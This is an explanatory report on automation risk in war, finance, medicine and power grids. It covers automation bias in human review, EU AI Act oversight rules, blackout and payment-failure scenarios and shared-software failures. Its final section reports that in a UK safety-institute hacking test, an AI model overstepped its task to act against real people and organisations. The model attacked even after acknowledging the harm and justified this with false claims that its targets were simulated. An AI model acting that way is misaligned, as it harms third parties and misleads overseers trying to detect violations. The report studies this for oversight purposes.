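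The government's argument is strongest against a company that could switch off a system during a battle. It is weaker against a restriction written into a contract beforehand, since the Pentagon can plan around it or buy from someone else. The memorandum's ban on blocking use could cover both. It might even cover a refusal trained into the model, which can stop a soldier's request without anyone at the company knowing.

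The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that sells to the military now has a strong financial reason not to ask for limits like Anthropic's.

Even if Anthropic had won, its limits would have applied only to its own models. The memorandum orders the military to use several suppliers, and a rival could accept the work that Anthropic refused. Limits on the military's use of any company's AI would have to come from Congress or the Pentagon.

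### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, but left open whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries called a text produced by the group's Dutch chair a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

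The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged them to start negotiating a new binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts more supporters, but according to Jurist, the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating.

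Supporters of a binding treaty argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Russia replied that those laws already govern autonomous weapons, and also objected on procedural grounds. The United States preferred voluntary rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That may be true, but a treaty could allow accurate weapons while banning those that search for people.

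The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The conference therefore gave the expert group a weaker task. The group will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The group will now draft a whole agreement rather than elements of one, but the disagreement over binding rules is no closer to a solution. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

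The talks also share the directive's blind spot, since a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that only proposes targets.

If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, the United States or Russia could still block it. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as countries did for landmines in 1997. That treaty banned anti-personnel mines for its members, but the United States and Russia never joined.

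## Whether human review prevents harm

Rules on AI in banks, hospitals and armies often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. To do that, a reviewer needs enough time, information from outside the software, the skill to judge it, the authority to stop the action, and the freedom to refuse without penalty. A reviewer who lacks any of these may approve mistakes that careful checking would have caught.

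### Thirty-six seconds per case

Suppose one reviewer must approve or reject 1,000 proposals in a ten-hour shift. That leaves 36 seconds per proposal, or about 32 with an hour of breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who takes no breaks can check 60 proposals and must approve the other 940 unchecked. Checking all 1,000 in one shift would take 17 such reviewers.

Whether 36 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to look up. In a July 2026 study of mammogram readers, the median reading time was 25 to 34 seconds, depending on how many spots the AI had marked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Those readers had the images in front of them, but a bank analyst who needs to phone a customer or an officer who needs newer satellite images could not finish in that time.

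Lack of time may not explain every bad approval. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. It points instead to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If the paper is right, raising that level would have helped more than giving officers more time.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

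In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
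| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the last 40 suggestions, 28 were correct, so someone who accepted them all would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would correct five or six of the 12 errors but also change about five of the correct suggestions. They would be right about 71% of the time, so their review would add almost nothing. The least experienced group would be right about 62% of the time, which is worse than the software alone.

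These figures do not show how often radiologists are misled in clinics. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that it made far more errors than real products do, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

Reviewers may find it even harder to notice what software has missed. In the July 2026 study, ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. When it marked something falsely, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they raised fewer false alarms than when working alone. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a person who checks only a system's alerts is a weak safeguard against its misses.

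Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly reported a bulging blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the AI. Each group made only 30 such ratings, so chance may partly explain why this result differs from that of the mammogram experiment.

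### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, some of it wrong, that was attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. This pattern fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much, though changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

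Kahn and her co-authors repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier trials, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as performance in practice rounds. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but the experiment can't show that this training caused the difference. It also did not reproduce the boredom of a long shift or the fear of being attacked.

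The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem in itself. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and about 44% of trials included AI advice. That gives roughly 519 easier trials with advice, nearly the same as the 516 trials in the comparison.

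Human reviewers can cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### When people and software do better together

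An accurate model does not necessarily make its user more accurate. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. The doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much more capable, but doctors would still need to know when to accept their advice.

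Breast screening provides better evidence that combining human judgment with AI helps. In the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it does not show that radiologists using AI do better than AI alone.

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did make that comparison. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any scan that the AI scored above a threshold also went to a group discussion. Among about 55,600 women, the two radiologists found 250 cancers, the AI alone found 246, and all three readers together found 269. Some gain was likely, because a third reader can only add scans to the discussion. Adding one also means more discussions and possibly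 more false alarms. But the gain was possible because the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's result, so it could not lead them to dismiss a correct suspicion.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as reaching one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain the difference between the screening trials and the GPT-4 trial. If Sánchez is right, targeting software should link each proposal to its evidence, with dates, so that an officer can spot an old record like the one at Minab.

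### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may lose skill when software does much of their work. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after this change. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after.

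The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, because the two groups of patients differed and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, but they kept no clear benefit after they stopped.

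The Norwegian result does not settle the question, because its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in some other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Clinics could look for a decline by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find.

### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer may take the blame despite having had little control over a system that other people designed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person's blame protects the technology's reputation.

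Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Their mistake made the accident much worse, but the information they had in the control room about the water was misleading. Managers had also chosen not to shut the reactor down despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

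In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

There is still a good argument for naming a responsible person, because otherwise the developer, the buyer and the user can all blame each other, and a victim has nobody to question. Responsibility may also improve the review. Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias (Medical Xpress, 2023).

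That argument works only if the named person can change what went wrong. A reviewer can fairly answer for ignoring a clear warning, but the manager who assigned 1,000 cases should answer for leaving only 36 seconds for each. The US market access rule places some responsibility on management by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings at once made a mistake, but so did whoever designed a screen that allowed it.

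### The penalty for saying no

The prospect of blame can also discourage reviewers from overriding a machine. "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong," Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, says in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*.

Unequal penalties can lead a reviewer to approve decisions that are probably wrong. If an employer punishes a wrong refusal nine times as severely as a wrong approval, a reviewer who wants to avoid punishment should refuse only when the chance that the software is wrong exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%, which is still far too high when the decision is whether to bomb a building that might be a school.

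Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI might have played a part. Recording the reasons for each decision would give a careful doctor some protection, whether they followed the recommendation or rejected it.

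### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of the conditions for good review. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

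The Act sets no minimum time per case, does not expressly forbid penalties for refusing, and does not generally require a second source of information. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on street cameras, where two people must usually confirm a match separately.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI. Some received advice from a language model, with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

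Coverage differs sharply between the four sectors.

| Sector | Does Article 14 apply? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Yes, to AI safety components in electricity supply, but not to relays that only follow fixed rules | 2 December 2027 |
| Finance | Yes, to credit scoring of individuals, but not to fraud detection. Securities trading is not on the high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| Medicine | Yes, to AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |
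| War | No, the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | None |

The duties for grids and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, The National Law Review reports. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26.

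### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

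The article has little bearing on power grids, whose controls rarely make decisions about individuals, and the regulation does not cover national defence. The article matters most to bank customers and, to a lesser extent, patients. A bank might argue that the article doesn't apply when an employee makes the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument on 7 December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, but it called the details a trade secret and said the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked.

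The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a bank's analysts almost always follow, although a law against financial crime might authorise the decision. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether analysts are checking the score, because careful analysts would also agree with a good one. A better test would be to plant known errors. If an organisation hid 20 false proposals among a reviewer's 1,000 and the reviewer rejected only four, this would suggest that review stops roughly a fifth of such errors. The organisation could then remove the other 16 before anyone acted on them and give the reviewer fewer cases.

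## Worst cases and failures shared between sectors

Past incidents are a poor guide to the worst cases, because the most destructive failures are rare and may not have occurred yet. Insurers, governments and researchers therefore write scenarios and calculate their effects. Most published scenarios begin with a cyber attack or a technical fault rather than a mistake by an automated decision system. They are still useful here because a long blackout does much the same harm whatever starts it.

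### A blackout that lasts for weeks

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers take control of 50 generators in the northeastern United States and burn them out. The blackout affects 93 million people. Some areas get power back within a day, while others wait for weeks. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The larger figure is a five-year total and assumes the loss of 100 generators, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion*.

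Lloyd's judged the scenario improbable but, by a benchmark of once in 200 years, likely enough that insurers should prepare for it. No attack of this kind had happened, so the probability rests on expert judgement. In the scenario, the hackers also have to disable the generators' safety systems, and protection relays stop the attack at 57% of the infected control rooms.

In *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, Sue Wing and colleagues (2025) combined customer surveys with a model of the economy around Chicago. A two-week blackout there would cost up to $17.1 billion, according to USC Price's *New research method provides deeper insights into the cost of power outages*. More than 70% of that would come from coping measures, such as buying a generator or staying in a hotel. The local utility, Commonwealth Edison, helped fund the study, and utilities can use such figures to justify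 spending.

Commonwealth Edison serves about nine million people. At the same cost per person, a blackout affecting 93 million would cost roughly $180 billion, fairly close to Lloyd's lower figure. The match only weakly supports that figure, because the two estimates assume different outages and count different losses.

Simple cost estimates can also be too high. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026) found in *Zero Energy Day* that economic activity in Chile fell by 35% on the day of a national blackout, but that half of the loss was recovered on later days. A long blackout would probably allow less recovery, because people can postpone a purchase by a day more easily than by two weeks.

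The number of deaths from a blackout depends heavily on the weather. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulated a five-day heat wave in three American cities. In the blackout version, nobody has power for 48 hours, and it returns gradually over the next 72.

| City | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
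| Atlanta | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 19 | About 13,250 |

Phoenix is hotter than the other two cities, and nearly every home there relies on air conditioning. The simulation keeps everyone at home, with no evacuation or emergency cooling centres, so its Phoenix figure is too high as a forecast. But the figure also leaves out deaths from lack of treatment, even though more than 800,000 people in the simulation need emergency care in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency beds. As a rough check, Stone and colleagues point out that heat killed about 1.6% of the area's homeless people in 2021, compared with 0.9% of the whole population in the simulation. However, the 2021 deaths occurred over a whole warm season.

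### Payments frozen across a country

The closest published estimate of the cost of a national payments failure is a global one. Lloyd's (2023) estimates that a hypothetical cyber attack on a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The US loss is less than 1% of the country's output over that period.

Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* explains that the $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack that differ in severity, so the worst version would cost more. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the researchers expect such an attack about once in 30 years. That implies a 29% chance within a decade, which is surprisingly high for an event that has never happened. The Lloyd's market also sells cyber insurance,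 which gives it a reason to publicise large losses.

British officials plan for smaller failures. In the National Risk Register's *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank*, one large bank's systems stop working and then run only partly for two days. The register's *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure* describes a fault at a firm that the whole financial system relies on, with effects across the economy.

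If most of a country's banks used the same fraud-detection model, a faulty update might make it block nearly every payment, even without an attacker. The banks could switch it off within hours or days, but they would then have to choose between letting some fraudulent payments through and leaving honest customers without money.

### A faulty diagnostic model used nationwide

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for this case, and a calculation helps explain why. Suppose hospitals use one model to screen 800,000 sepsis patients a year, and a faulty update makes it miss an extra 5% of them, or 40,000 people. Staff notice most of these patients anyway, but they treat 10,000 of the 40,000 late. If the delay raises their risk of death by five percentage points, 500 more people die in a year.

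All three percentages are invented. If each were three times as high, the total would be 13,500. Hospitals could measure the first percentage by testing the model on old records. The other two are harder to measure, because researchers would need to know what staff would have done without the software.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

In one plausible path to nuclear war, two countries are already fighting with conventional weapons. One country's drone loses its radio link, misidentifies the other's early-warning radar as an air-defence radar, and attacks it. The second country's software classifies the loss of the radar as the start of a nuclear attack, and that country's leaders have minutes to decide whether to launch. An officer had better reasons to doubt the false alarm of 1983 because it came in peacetime.

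A team led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. The estimate assumes that burning cities would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise that high. Even without famine, strikes on large cities could kill many millions.

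The probability of nuclear war is even less certain. If the yearly chance had been 1% since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding nuclear war until now. At 0.1% a year, it would have had a 93% chance. The absence of a nuclear war is compatible with either figure, and neither measures how much automation adds to the risk.

### What stops when the power fails

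A blackout can cause failures in the other sectors. The National Risk Register's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* describes a loss of power across Great Britain that also disrupts phones, the internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas. A few customers would regain intermittent power within hours, but full restoration could take up to seven days, and some critical services might take months to recover. According to NESO, the grid operator, Britain has never had a total shutdown, so these times are untested.

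Anything without backup power stops immediately. In the surveys for the Chicago study, 71% of large businesses had some backup power, compared with 22% of small businesses and 12% of households. How long backup power lasts varies widely between sites, so the durations below are rough.

| Service | What usually stops first | Typical backup |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Equipment outside the emergency circuits, often including much of the air conditioning | Generators start within seconds and have fuel for one to four days |
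| Mobile phones | Masts without batteries | From nothing to several hours |
| Payments | Shop tills, cash machines and internet connections | Often nothing in shops, but one to three days of generator fuel at banks' data centres |

Card readers have batteries, but most need a phone or internet connection to approve a payment, so a bank's customers can be unable to buy food even while its computers are running normally.

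Generators also make hospitals dependent on fuel deliveries. A hospital with fuel for 72 hours needs two deliveries to get through a seven-day blackout. The depot needs electricity to pump the fuel, the driver needs a working phone to receive the order, and every other hospital in the region needs fuel at about the same time. If the first delivery doesn't arrive, a generator that passed its monthly test can still run out of fuel on the fourth day.

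Grid engineers need phones to coordinate the restoration of power after a blackout. Phone failures at power companies hampered the recovery from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and a longer blackout would drain more batteries before engineers could restart the grid.

### CrowdStrike and common-cause failure

Sectors can also fail together because they use the same software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. The update crashed millions of Microsoft Windows computers. Many could not restart normally to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

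The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) reported that some hospitals had little or no trouble, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Failures at local emergency call centres also affected hospitals. Staff at banks in several countries couldn't log in, and some customers had trouble with apps or card payments.

The cause was an undetected error in a configuration file, according to AHA's (2024) summary of CrowdStrike's preliminary report. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already reached customers around the world. If the company had first sent it to 1% of computers and waited two hours, the other 99% would have been unaffected. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages from then on.

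Backup computers offer little protection if they run the same program. Engineers often describe this with a number called β, the share of failures that disable every copy of a system at once. If each copy is down for a fraction p of the time, the chance that two copies are down together is roughly

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

Suppose a hospital's main records system and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently (β = 0), both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both are down about 0.11% of the time, or about eleven times as often. A third identical copy would reduce this only to 0.10%. A backup that runs different software, or a stack of paper forms, would help much more.

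Regulators have to look beyond single companies to find such weaknesses. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* describes how trouble at an outside supplier can spread through important banks and markets. In its annual report on the firms behind payments and settlement, the Bank of England (2026) writes that "resilience must extend beyond individual firms to the system as a whole."

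### Are a few AI models becoming a shared component?

General-purpose AI models could become a shared component like Falcon, because a few companies supply most of the best ones. Adoption in 2026 differs greatly between the four sectors.

| Sector | Uses of language models | Likely effect of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Alarm assistants, mostly in research and demonstrations | Operators go back to their ordinary alarm screens |
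| Finance | Summarising cases and drafting reports on suspicious payments | Backlogs, or the same omission in many banks' summaries |
| Medicine | Renewing prescriptions in Utah, checking clinicians' notes in Kenya, advising consumers | The same bad advice to many patients |
| War | Searching and summarising intelligence in Maven | Slower targeting, or the same mistake in many target lists |

No language model yet controls a grid's frequency or fires a missile defence system, so suddenly losing one would not cause a blackout. But language models are becoming a shared component of the work people rely on to make decisions. OpenAI supplied the model for both the Kenyan clinics and ChatGPT Health, and Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven. No public evidence shows that all four sectors depend on any single model, but companies often don't disclose which model their product uses. Regulators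 could find out by requiring banks, hospitals and grid operators to report which models their important software uses.

A shared error is more dangerous than an outage because the software keeps running, which makes the problem less obvious. If an update made a model more likely to leave dates out of its summaries, a bank analyst might not notice that an address was out of date, and an intelligence officer might miss the same problem in a building record. Each would see a single ordinary mistake and have no reason to contact the other.

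A customer can also lose its model in a contract dispute, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Using several suppliers, as the White House has ordered, protects the military against losing one of them. It protects less against errors that different companies' models share, and a test in Britain suggests that they share some.

### What a British test found

In July 2026, during UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests of AI models' hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often attacked even when it acknowledged, in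 answer to direct questions, that this would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models.

The 21% rate (nine out of 43) doesn't measure how often deployed models break their limits, because the test conditions differed greatly from those in which a bank would use a model to summarise payments. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they were capable of. Cyber Daily reports that a setup error also left the task with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

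To estimate a real-world rate from the test result, we would need to know how often deployed models meet similar conditions. Suppose companies give a model 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 resembles the test. At the test's failure rate, the model would break its limits 21 times a day. If only one task in 10 million resembled the test, it would do so about once every five days. Working safety filters could lower both figures, and longer tasks with less supervision could raise them.

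Companies could measure the rate directly by checking a random sample of real tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks its limits in fewer than one task in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 tasks and find no violations. The checkers would also have to recognise violations. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this could be difficult, because the models often gave invalid justifications, such as claiming that the people they were attacking were only part of a simulation.
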